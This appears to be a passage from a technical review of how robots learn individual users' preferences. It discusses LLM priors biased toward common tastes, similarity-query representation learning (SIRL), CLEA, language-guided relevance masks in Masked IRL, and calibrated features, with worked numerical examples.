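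Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, raised the score slightly, to 61%. They train a small model on one user's arrangements and call a language model only when the small model gives its top two places similar probabilities. For example, if it gives one shelf a probability of 0.42 and another 0.35, the gap of 0.07 is below their threshold of 0.15, so the language model chooses the place. They called the language model for 23% of objects. The small model alone scored 59%, the same as ContextSortLM, even though it had learned only from the user's own arrangements.

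When their design is uncertain, it queries a language model, whereas PLGA queries the user. The difference matters for people with unusual habits. If someone's own examples don't show where an object goes, a language model will tend to suggest the usual place, and only the user can say whether that is right.

Collin and Ayub also tested less typical households, such as one where everything has to be within low reach. The language-model method scored 25%, the small model 38% and the combination 39%. Most of the gap arose because the language model often put away objects that were supposed to stay where they were, so the scores are not strong evidence that language models struggle with unusual tastes. For objects that did need a new place, the language model was right 30% of the time and the small model 17%. A language model invented the households, so the results may not carry over to real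 people.

### Why common tastes have an advantage

PLGA and TidyBot both rely on a language model's predictions of what people usually want. This helps users with common tastes from the start, but users with unusual tastes have to provide evidence against the model's predictions.

Suppose a language model initially assigns a 95% probability to a new user sorting clothes by type and 5% to sorting by colour, and that people follow their own rule nine times in ten. If Omar sorts by colour and puts a white shirt in the drawer, his choice is nine times as likely under the colour rule as under the type rule. This raises the odds of the colour rule from 5:95 to 45:95, or a probability of 32%. A second white shirt raises it to 81%. But a white sock in the drawer is equally likely under both rules, so even ten of them would leave the probability at 5%. A user who sorts by type gets the right result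 without giving any examples.

Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model to estimate trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and used the answers as a starting point for predicting people's choices. Across seven datasets, on subjects from train travel to credit cards, this improved the first predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no information. On most of the datasets, however, the model did almost as well without any details about the individual, so its estimates mainly described the typical user.

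Recommendation systems show a similar bias towards what is popular. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) found that when a language model described people's taste in music, those who liked popular tracks got better recommendations. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) found that written summaries of viewing histories led to less novel suggestions from a narrower part of the catalogue. Its explanation is that language models learn from far more text about popular titles, which biases the summaries towards those titles. TidyBot also works from summaries, which could leave out a person's unusual habits in the same way.

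Peng and colleagues also note that training text from the internet doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a robot's model of its user can become a mostly Western template. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that language models stuck to social norms about privacy and gifts in everyday situations where people were more flexible.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models' ratings of text match people's ratings less well when people disagree with one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's better-known claim that different models give strikingly similar answers. The finding about ratings isn't among the three results they challenge.

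Common sense explains only part of how people tidy. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room and asked them why. The answers supported four separate considerations: what fits the space, what people use often, what belongs together, and where others would expect to find things. A language model can estimate the last from text, but it can't infer how often Omar uses his mug unless someone provides that information.

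A robot can ask about such habits while the person is using the object. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that watches through the user's smart glasses and works out what the robot still needs to know about an object. As someone pours coffee, it might ask whose mug that is. In a tidying task with 18 people, overall workload was about the same whether participants decided what to teach, answered questions afterwards, or answered them along the way. But the robot's questions made it easier for participants to keep track of what it still had to learn. Eleven preferred answering along the way because they could see the object in question. Others found the interruptions annoying and would rather have finished tidying first.

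## Asking users which movements are alike

Language models are biased toward common tastes, so one alternative is to learn from people alone which factors a robot should track. People can't always name those factors, but they may still respond to them. Suppose Ruth watches three clips of a robot carrying coffee across a table. In two, the cup stays close to the tabletop, passing to the left of a vase in one and to the right in the other. In the third, the cup travels at head height. Ruth can tell that the two low movements are more alike, even if she has never thought about how high a robot should carry her coffee.

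*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned such judgements into a training method called similarity-based implicit representation learning. In a *similarity query*, the user sees three movements and picks the two most alike. A network learns a representation from the answers, and the robot then learns each user's reward on top of it. The idea is that two movements seem alike if, and only if, they match on everything that matters, however differently the robot's joints moved.

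In contrastive training on images, designers decide what counts as alike, but here the users do.

### The triplet loss

Let φ(ξ) be the list of numbers that the network produces for a movement ξ. The distance between two movements is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the user picks P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

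Each half is zero once the odd one out is farther away than the chosen partner by at least the margin α. Suppose the network describes each movement with two numbers and α is 1. Ruth's answer then gives these losses as training moves the points:

| | Low, left of the vase | Low, right of the vase | High | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| After the low pair moves together | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
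| After the high one moves away | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |

In the top row, the low movements are 4 apart and each is 2 from the high one, so each half of the loss is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. By the bottom row, the side of the vase affects the representation much less than height does.

The network is then frozen, and each user answers ordinary pairwise preference questions. A small reward network for each user takes φ(ξ) as input and is trained on their answers using the Bradley-Terry formula.

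### Simulated users

Bobu and colleagues tried this in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe each movement. In JacoRobot, an arm with seven joints carries a cup over a table near a laptop and a person, and describing each movement takes 2,037 numbers. Four features mattered in each environment. For the arm, they were its height above the table, whether it held the cup upright, and its distances from the laptop and from the person.

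They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting a representation:

- training a network to compress and reconstruct the movements, with no human input
- training on the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all four features equally
- training on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
- leaving the network at its random starting weights

Every method that used human answers received the same number, from 100 to 1,000. With 1,000 answers, SIRL's representation predicted the four features best in both environments, and the rewards built on it best predicted the choices of 20 new simulated users. With only 100 answers, SIRL was no better than the random network at predicting choices in JacoRobot.

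In GridRobot, splitting the preferences among 50 people produced a worse representation than the random network. Even with 1,000 answers, each person contributed only 20, which is very little evidence about any one person's reward. A random network learns no patterns, useful or false. Training on 10 people worked better than training on 50 or one in GridRobot, so a designer who pre-trains on preferences has to guess how many people to include. Similarity answers avoid that choice as long as everyone judges similarity the same way.

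Each simulated user calculated the four true features for all three movements and picked the closest pair, so none ignored a feature or used an extra one. The simulations show that SIRL can recover a shared representation from clean answers, but they don't test whether real users share one.

### Ten people and two features

The user study kept only two features of the arm's movement, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds, heard a description of both features and each answered 100 similarity queries. Bobu and colleagues trained one shared representation on the combined answers.

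The participants were then assigned preferences, such as keeping the robot high above the table because there was smoke in the kitchen. Each person made 100 choices between pairs of movements. The reward network learned from 70 of these choices and predicted the other 30.

The shared representation was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features. It also led to better predictions of people's choices (p = 0.025). To test whether it would work for someone new, Bobu and colleagues retrained it on nine people's similarity answers and tested it on the tenth person's choices, repeating this for each participant. The results for the left-out participants looked almost the same as before (p = 0.043).

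These effects were much smaller than in the simulations. The reported statistics imply that the type of representation explained about 25% of the variation in accuracy, or 21% for newcomers. When simulated choices replaced the real ones, the figure rose to 47%, so noise in people's choices was part of the problem. The interface was also part of it, because participants saw a three-dimensional movement on a flat screen, and some found that their judgement changed when they turned the view.

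The newcomer test is encouraging for people who care about the same things as the group. But every newcomer had heard about the same two features as the other nine and had a preference about one or both. None of them cared about a factor that the others had ignored, such as the colour of the mug in Omar's case.

### When one person in ten cares about colour

SIRL assumes that people share a representation and differ only in how they weigh what is in it. Suppose instead that nine people in ten judge similarity by how high the robot carries a mug, while Omar judges it by the mug's colour. They all watch the same clips:

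- A: a blue mug, carried low
- B: a red mug, carried low
- C: a blue mug, carried high

The nine pick A and B, and Omar picks A and C. Let c be the squared distance that the representation puts between blue and red, and h the squared distance between low and high. A and B are then c apart, A and C are h apart, and B and C are c + h apart. With a margin of 1, the losses are:

- for each of the nine: max(c − h + 1, 0) + max(1 − h, 0)
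- for Omar: max(h − c + 1, 0) + max(1 − c, 0)

Suppose neither distance can exceed 1. If the representation keeps both factors, with c = h = 1, everyone's loss is 1. If it drops colour, with c = 0 and h = 1, the nine each have a loss of 0 and Omar has a loss of 3, so the average is 0.3. Training therefore drops colour. It would keep colour only if more than a third of people answered as Omar does.

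These clips are designed so that colour and height conflict. If each clip's colour and height are random instead, the threshold falls from a third to a quarter, which is still far more than one person in ten.

Pooling doesn't have to erase colour. If the network can stretch its distances, it can set c = 1 and h = 2. The nine still have no loss, Omar's falls to 2, and the average is 0.2, which is better than dropping colour. The outcome depends on the network's capacity. SIRL's network described each movement with just six numbers. If a population cares about many more than six factors, the network is most likely to drop the ones that few people base their answers on.

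Omar's later choices couldn't restore colour to the representation, because it is frozen by then. Bobu and colleagues also tried letting the representation change during reward learning, and SIRL did worse. But every simulated user in those tests cared about the same features, so there was no lost factor to recover.

Psychologists have found that people differ in how much weight they give colour when they judge similarity. In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, people rated how alike items of different colours and orientations were. Across the group, the two mattered almost equally, with orientation accounting for 50.2% of the variation in the fitted model and colour for 49.8%. But one person put more weight on orientation and two others put more on colour. These differences held when people rated the same pairs in the opposite order, so they were not just noise.

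A pooled model can also look better than it is. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* examines a standard technique for turning similarity ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. Such a map often fits the average ratings very well even when it fits none of the individuals who gave them. A robot maker who checks a shared representation only against pooled answers could miss that it doesn't fit individual users.

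### Noticing a factor without caring about it

The calculation assumed that the nine people who don't care about colour also disregard it when they compare clips, but they may not. Ruth will drink from any mug, but she can see that two of the mugs are blue. If she groups the clips by what she sees, her answer helps keep colour in the representation. In the example with A, B and C, three people like her would be enough to keep it there, because with Omar they would make up four in ten.

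Pooling similarity answers also works better than pooling preferences when users have opposite tastes. If some people want blue mugs and others want red ones, their preferences cancel out in a pooled reward, but both groups would agree that two blue mugs are more alike than a blue one and a red one. The shared representation can therefore keep colour, and each person's reward can favour the colour they want.

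But this defence works against the method's other purpose of leaving out what doesn't matter. If people group movements by everything they notice, the representation will keep the background, the sound of the motors and other things that are nuisance for everybody, and each user will have to answer more comparisons. For the method to work, people must count a factor if it could matter to someone on some task, and ignore it otherwise. Bobu and colleagues hope that people do roughly this, drawing on a general sense of the jobs they might give a robot.

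Some participants in Bobu and colleagues' study struggled to trade off the two features. If one pair of movements matches in height and another in distance from the laptop, participants have to decide which difference is bigger or more important, and deciding what is important comes close to stating a preference. The researchers concluded that the answers might not be entirely free of preference.

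This happened even though participants answered the similarity queries before they received their assigned preferences. People at home would already have their own preferences, which could influence their answers more. The representation also worked slightly better for the six people whose assigned preference involved both features. This may mean it had partly merged height with distance from the laptop, which would make it harder to learn a preference about only one of them.

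The experimenters named the two features in advance, and they admit that this almost "engineered" what participants paid attention to. The study therefore can't show whether people who weren't told the features would group mugs by colour, by height or by something else.

### One shared representation or one for each user

Giving Omar his own representation would protect his interest in colour, but he would have to supply all the answers himself. The study pooled 1,000 similarity answers, 100 from each person. Ten separate representations, each built from 1,000 answers, would have required 10,000. In a later study with a different robot, people took an average of 27 seconds to choose their favourite of three behaviours. At that pace, 100 answers would take 45 minutes and 1,000 would take seven and a half hours.

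*One for All* (2022) gives a formula for this saving. It studies people who share a measure of distance between items but have different ideals, and who reveal them through noisy comparisons. With d dimensions and K people, they need on the order of d² + Kd comparisons in total, or d + d²/K each. The d² is the price of learning the shared measure, and the group splits it. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios in this table mean anything:

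| People sharing the measure | Comparisons each, 6 dimensions | Comparisons each, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 16,512 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1,766 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 292 |

With six dimensions, ten people who pool their answers each need less than a quarter as many as someone working alone. With 128 dimensions, each needs about a ninth as many. Pooling would also reduce the number Omar needs, but only if the shared measure includes colour.

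One compromise is to share the dimensions but let each person weight them differently from the start, when the network learns from similarity answers. *Processing bimodal stimuli* fits such weights for each participant. In the example with the three clips, Omar would get a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on height, and the other nine would get the reverse. With c = h = 1, everyone's loss would then be zero. The nine would no longer push colour out of the representation, because their weight on it is 0. This method requires recording who gave each answer, and it adds only one weight per dimension for each person.

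Some recent reward models do the same with preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. The weights can be positive or negative, so one user can reward what another penalises.

Even this arrangement is limited in what it can learn. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies language models that share a representation across users and learn separate weights for each user. It measures performance by regret, the total amount by which the system's picks fall short of each user's best option. Kang proved that regret can stay bounded, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction in the representation that could change someone's best option. If they don't, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for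 a broad class of learning methods.

If nobody cares about colour, the choices contain no evidence about how to represent it. One person in ten who cares is enough to satisfy Kang's condition, which averages the squares and products of people's weights, but the evidence is weak. If Omar's weight on colour is 1 and the other nine people's weights are 0, the average square is 0.1, compared with 1 if everyone cared as much as he does.

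A test of whether a shared representation serves people like Omar should report their results separately, because an average can look good when nine users are satisfied and one is badly served. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports separate scores for the majority and the minority as the minority's share changes, using a language model trained on film reviews. The SIRL study instead averaged its results over its ten participants.

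### Learning from what people try out

Answering similarity queries is a chore users must do before they benefit from the robot. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, collect comparable information while people set up a robot for themselves. Their method, CLEA, treats the options a person tries as similar to one another, and does the same for the options the person passes over.

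Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. Each person designed four signals, one each for when the robot was idle, was searching, had the item, and had found it but needed help. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. People chose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. The interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and people could try any of them on the robot. Unlike the SIRL participants, who were assigned preferences, they could design any signals they liked.

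CLEA forms each triplet from two options the person tried and one they ignored, or from one they tried and two they ignored. It applies the same two-sided loss as SIRL. If someone tries 10 options out of 100, there are 44,100 possible triplets, but they overlap so much that they contain far less information than 44,100 separate answers would. On average, participants tried about 73 options and spent 9 seconds on each.

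A separate group of 42 people then ranked sets of five behaviours, ten times each. Dennler and colleagues compared seven representations. One was a random network, one was a large pre-trained model, and two came from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. The other three used CLEA, either alone or combined with one of the autoencoders. For each participant, a reward network learned from 70% of the data and predicted the rest:

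| Representation | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEA alone | 95.5% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| CLEA with a standard autoencoder | 97.4% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| CLEA with a variational autoencoder | 81.0% | 80.0% | 93.6% |

On videos and sounds, CLEA combined with a standard autoencoder did significantly better than the methods without CLEA. On head movements, the random network did about as well as the best CLEA versions, so what people had explored contributed little to the high accuracy there.

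Dennler and colleagues also tested how quickly they could find a person's favourite using a simple linear reward. They used representations of five sizes, from 8 to 128 numbers, for each of the three parts of a signal. A version of CLEA came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, compared with about six expected by chance, since three of the seven methods used CLEA. But CLEA by itself won only once. Ten of the wins went to CLEA combined with a variational autoencoder, which had the lowest accuracy in the table, so a designer would have to choose a version to suit the type of reward.

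The success with new people suggests that much of what the first group explored was relevant to others. But the behaviours in the rankings all resembled signals the first group had designed, so someone who wanted a kind of signal that none of the 25 had thought of might have found nothing like it to rank.

CLEA also pools everyone's triplets, so it carries the same risk for Omar as SIRL does. If nine people choose what to try by height and he chooses by colour, their triplets can outweigh his. The ignored options are another problem, because two of them may have nothing in common except that neither looked interesting. A person might skip one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too cheerful, and CLEA would still sometimes pull the two together.

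Once a representation exists, the robot has to learn each person's weights on it, and the choice of questions affects whether people think the teaching is working. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that always asking the most informative question means offering behaviours the robot currently rates as equal. As the robot's estimate improves, the user rates these behaviours close to zero, so someone who has taught the robot well keeps seeing options they don't much like. Their algorithm samples around the user's current favourites, groups the samples into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster. The options improve over time but remain different enough to rank. People who used it to teach an arm to hand over objects, and another robot to make expressive gestures, preferred it to the alternatives.

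Exploration is a limited source of data too, because people explore most when a robot is new to them. Dennler and colleagues expect CLEA to be less effective with robots that people already know well, since someone who has found the settings they like has little reason to keep browsing. If Omar's tastes change after he stops browsing, the robot would need another way to detect the change.

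## Instructions that tell a robot what to ignore

The simplest way for people to show a robot that their wishes have changed is to tell it. If Omar puts his laptop on the table and tells the robot to stay away from it, the laptop's position starts to matter. If he later asks the robot only to keep the cup upright, the cup's tilt matters instead. A robot that could work out what matters from each instruction wouldn't need a fixed list of factors to ignore or a separate model for each user.

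Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) built a reward model along these lines in *Masked IRL*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works out a reward function from demonstrations, but demonstrations alone usually fit too many reward functions. Suppose Omar guides the arm in a curve around his laptop that happens to pass close to Ruth. He may want the cup far from the laptop, close to Ruth, or both. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" shows that he cares only about the distance from the laptop.

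### One reward model for many instructions

In these experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. The software describes each moment with 19 numbers:

- the position of the robot's hand (3 numbers)
- the hand's orientation (9)
- the person's position (3)
- the laptop's position (3)
- the height of the table (1)

A single network computes a reward from these numbers and the instruction. The instruction sets a scale and a shift for each of the 19 numbers, so the laptop's position can affect the reward strongly under one instruction and only slightly under another. In principle, the network could learn from demonstrations alone to ignore the person when the instruction concerns only the laptop. With few demonstrations it often doesn't, because the person's position may happen to predict the route as well as the laptop's does.

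Hwang and colleagues therefore add a relevance mask like the one in PLGA, but over the 19 numbers instead of pixels. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the numbers, and gives each number a 1 or a 0. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop, and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

### A penalty for reacting to the wrong things

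The mask enters training through an extra loss:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s is the state at one step of the demonstration, ℓ is the instruction and r is the reward. The mask entry for element j is mⱼ, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to element j. If the mask marks element j as relevant, 1 − mⱼ is 0, so a change in the reward adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise, any change in the reward adds to the loss.

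Consider a simpler robot that moves along a line and keeps track of three positions: its hand at 3, the laptop at 7 and a person at 1. The instruction is to stay away from the laptop, so the mask is (1, 1, 0). Suppose that training has so far produced this reward:

r = |hand − laptop| − 0.5 × |hand − person|

The second part is a false lesson. In the demonstrations, moving away from the laptop also meant moving towards the person, so the robot learned to like being near people. The reward in this state is 4 − 1 = 3. Adding 0.6 to each position in turn gives:

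| Element | Mask | New reward | Change | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Laptop | 1 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the person's position adds to the loss. If training cuts the position's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, its contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and at a weight of zero it contributes nothing.

The full training objective is

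J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula to many options by treating a movement's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on the real robot.

The penalty does much the same job as data augmentation, except that the instruction now determines which factors the software alters.

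### Why a penalty works better than deletion

A more obvious use of the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), which describes the filter that PLGA builds on, does this with pictures.

If the mask mistakenly has a zero for the laptop, deletion hides the laptop's position from the reward model, just as a colour-blind representation hides the colour of Omar's mug. With the penalty, the reward model still receives all 19 numbers, so the demonstrations can outweigh the mask.

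Here is a rough calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose the reward puts weight w on distance from the laptop, the right weight is 1, and the demonstrations add an error of 10(1 − w)² for any other value. The random additions average 0.5, so a mistaken zero in the mask adds a penalty of about 0.5λw. The total is smallest at w = 1 − λ/40, so the reward keeps a weight of 0.75 on the laptop with λ = 10 and 0.975 with λ = 1. The demonstrations give no reason to track the person's position, so any penalty pushes its weight to zero.

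The protection depends on the strength of the evidence. If the demonstrations were only a fifth as informative, with an error of 2(1 − w)², a λ of 10 would reduce the laptop's weight to zero. It also helps if the language model makes different mistakes on different demonstrations, because a wrong zero in one of ten masks adds only a tenth as much to the average penalty as one that recurs in all ten.

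Robots that learn from camera images face the same choice. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) compared two methods that delete everything except the selected objects and the robot arm with one that keeps the whole image and adds a learned signal to the selected regions. The task was to put a can in its place. In one version, an obstacle that no mask covered could block the direct path.

| Method | Success with a clear path | Success with the obstacle |
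|---|---|---|
| Delete from the picture | 19% | 0% |
| Delete from a 3D scan | 84% | 7% |
| No masks | 82% | 75% |
| Masks as hints | 86% | 83% |

The 3D method did almost as well as the best one, except when the task depended on something outside its masks. But deletion sometimes works better. When the robot only had to place a cube, the 3D method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the method with hints.

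Deletion can also help when other objects look like the one the user asked for. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) use the instruction to decide what to erase. For "put spoon on towel", their software protects the spoon, the towel and the robot, and paints over other objects such as forks and spatulas. With 18 similar-looking objects on the table, erasing them raised success from 43.0% to 77.5%. Without a check that separates the real spoon from its look-alikes, success was only 65.0%, so errors in the mask mattered here too. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, erasing clutter consistently made the robot worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the surrounding objects gave the robot useful context, and that the painted-over areas sometimes distorted the scene.

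### Testing the penalty

Hwang and colleagues built their simulated users from five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the robot held the mug upright. Each user liked, disliked or didn't care about each feature. That allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who cares about none of them. In 50 of these, the user cares about one or two features, in 80 about three, and in 112 about four or five.

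The reward model first trained on 40 of these preferences, then briefly on 30 others, with demonstrations for each, before the test. The main measure was how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements.

The masks helped most when there were few demonstrations. With five demonstrations per preference, the reward model already generalised well, while a version given the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many to match it. Deletion with perfect masks also beat the version without masks. But deletion with GPT-4o's masks did poorly and fell further behind as the number of demonstrations grew, which fits the explanation above.

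For the real robot, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. The demonstrations covered 50 preferences, with two per preference in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. Hwang and colleagues then tested the model on new preferences, this time without further training, and measured how far its chosen movement fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks, so mask errors still reduce the benefit.

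They also report that the reward changed less when they added noise to the irrelevant numbers. This confirms that the penalty worked as intended, but it is weak evidence of better behaviour because training directly penalised such changes. The comparison of chosen movements is more convincing.

All of these preferences were assigned. The experts demonstrated what the experimenters specified, and the simulated users' instructions came from their known rewards. People at home often leave things out of their instructions. Suppose Ines tells the robot to stay away from the laptop and, as always, also steers it around her dog's rug. If the rug's position were one of the robot's inputs, the mask would have a zero for it, because the mask is built as if the instruction listed everything she cares about, and the instruction doesn't mention rugs. The penalty would then work against a preference her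 demonstrations clearly show.

It can also select only from the 19 numbers the designer provided. None describes a colour, so no instruction could make the robot attend to Omar's blue mug. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the researchers plan to add cameras, which would let the robot pick out elements of the scene for itself.

### Vague instructions and missed elements

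People also give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" without naming an object, or "table" without saying whether the robot should keep close to it. Before making a mask, Hwang and colleagues' software tries to complete the instruction by giving GPT-5 the original wording, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration rises well above the table where the shortest path doesn't, GPT-5 might return "stay away from the table". PLGA also guesses preferences from detours, but it has no instruction hinting at the reason for them.

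Hwang and colleagues tested this on six preferences, to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. They then compared the masks that GPT-4o produced from vague, clarified and clear instructions, using two measures. *Precision* is the share of elements marked relevant that really are relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant elements that the mask includes. The last two columns below convert their results into numbers of errors for an instruction where six elements matter:

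| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant elements missed | Irrelevant elements included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.6 |

Clarification clearly improved precision but not recall, although Hwang and colleagues write that it improved all the measures. Recall fell by 0.028, but that drop is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance.

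The two kinds of error affect the user very differently. If the mask includes a nuisance element, the reward model may still react to it, and the robot needs more demonstrations to learn that the element doesn't matter, as it would have without a mask. If the mask omits a signal, training pushes the reward to ignore something the user cares about, and the robot may carry coffee over the laptop that its owner told it to avoid.

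Hwang and colleagues also report that F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally, rose from 0.670 to 0.783. Taking the table's figures at face value, clarification removes about 2.6 irrelevant elements for every 0.17 relevant ones it loses, so it is worthwhile unless missing a relevant element is more than about 15 times as bad as including an irrelevant one. Missing one probably isn't that bad for a cup of water near a wooden bowl, but it could be for hot coffee near a laptop or a child.

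In almost a quarter of cases, the mask may also omit the object the user was talking about, a more serious problem than is apparent from the average recall. If every correct clarification produced a complete mask and every wrong one named the wrong object, the masks from wrong clarifications would keep the hand's position but lose the object's, which is half of the relevant elements. Average recall would then be 0.764 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.882, exactly the reported figure. The match may be a coincidence, because GPT-5 could also have named the right object but confused "close to" with "away from".

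Clarification still improved the final reward model, whose win rate on new preferences was 21.4% higher with clarified instructions and the penalty than with vague instructions and no mask. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the clarifications from its most accurate run.

The safest remedy is to get a clear instruction, because masks from clear instructions missed nothing in any of the five runs. A robot told to "stay away" could ask "from what?". Merker and colleagues showed that a robot can name the factor it is unsure about, and the same approach could check a doubtful mask before training begins.

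A system can also make mistakes easier to undo. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* found that over 105 trials, FLEX made 4 errors when removing irrelevant features, 6 when widening features, and 9 when adding them. If FLEX drops a feature the user cares about, the user can see the robot misbehave and type another correction, which gives FLEX a chance to add the feature back. But FLEX uses these corrections only to decide which features matter, so if someone types "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the request for more distance.

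### Factors that matter only in some situations

A mask has one entry for each element, but the same factor can matter in one part of a scene and not in another. Qi and Yang gave a simulated robot a kitchen task in which a green light on the stove meant it should take the pot off, and a red light meant it should put butter in the pot. The colours of the objects it handled were irrelevant. When training randomised colours across the whole picture, the robot succeeded in 25% of trials with a green light and 19% with a red one. When training randomised only the colours of the selected objects, and the robot used masks as hints, it succeeded in 88% and 71%. The two systems differed in more than the colour changes, so not all of the gain comes from protecting the light.

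Masks for separate regions can handle that case, but they don't help when a factor's importance depends on something else. Ruth may not mind how close the robot's hand comes to a cold stove but want it well away from a hot one. Distance from the stove sometimes matters to her, so by the definition used so far it is signal, and its mask entry must be 1. That entry lets the reward depend on distance but contains no information about heat, so the robot still has to learn from other evidence when distance matters and how much.

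A 2025 study of *calibrated features* offers a way to teach this. It separates a person's general priorities, such as how much they value safety, from the effect of the situation on each feature. The reward is

r = Σᵢ θᵢ · φ′ᵢ

where θᵢ is the person's weight on feature i. The calibrated feature φ′ᵢ is the output of a small network, which takes an ordinary measurement such as distance from the stove and adjusts it for the situation. Its value runs from 0, when the robot violates the feature, to 1, when it fully respects it.

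One simulated user in the study had this rule for the stove, with heat and distance both on a scale from 0 to 1:

φ′ = (distance + 1)² + 2(heat − 1)² − 3

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. When the stove is off, φ′ is always 1. The rule gives:

| Distance from the stove | Off | Heat 0.1 | Heat 0.5 | Heat 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
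| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the stove is off, every distance is equally good, so distance is a nuisance variable. At full heat, increasing the distance from 0.8 to 1.0 raises the score from 0.24 to 1.

### Questions about one feature at a time

A person teaches the robot such a rule by comparing pairs of situations. One picture might show the robot's hand near a hot stove, and the other might show it at the same distance from a cold one. The person says which picture shows the robot better respecting the distance to the stove, given the situation, or says that the two are equal. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as with ordinary preferences. But because the question is about a single feature, the answer doesn't also reflect the person's views on speed or how the robot holds the cup.

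The robot can then reuse the calibrated feature in other tasks. If Ruth has taught it how heat affects distance from the stove, it needs to learn only how much weight she gives that feature when it carries a pan instead of a cup.

In simulations, the researchers compared their method with others that learned a shared representation from preferences alone. All the methods learned from the same number of answers, followed by a few preference questions about a new reward. When the stove feature depended on heat and no other feature depended on the situation, the new method predicted 80.2% of choices after five preference questions in one environment, compared with 65.3% for the best of the others. When all three features depended on the situation, its lead was smaller, between 3.9 and 9.8 percentage points after five or ten questions. The new method had the advantage of starting with the basic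 features, such as distance from the stove.

The learned features were weakest in the case that matters most for indifference, often failing to show that distance was irrelevant when the stove was off or a cup was empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling. In the simulations, heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so the questions would almost never include a stove that was completely off. A robot that knows which settings are special, such as "off" and "empty", could make sure to ask about them.

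### Twelve people, four utensils and a stove

The researchers then asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to teach a robot their own preferences. In one task, participants showed how far the robot should keep a utensil from a person depending on the utensil's sharpness, using a spoon, a spatula, a fork and a knife. In the other, they showed how far the robot should keep its hand from a stove depending on the stove's heat. This time the heat had eight settings, including off, and the earlier failure with cold stoves did not recur.

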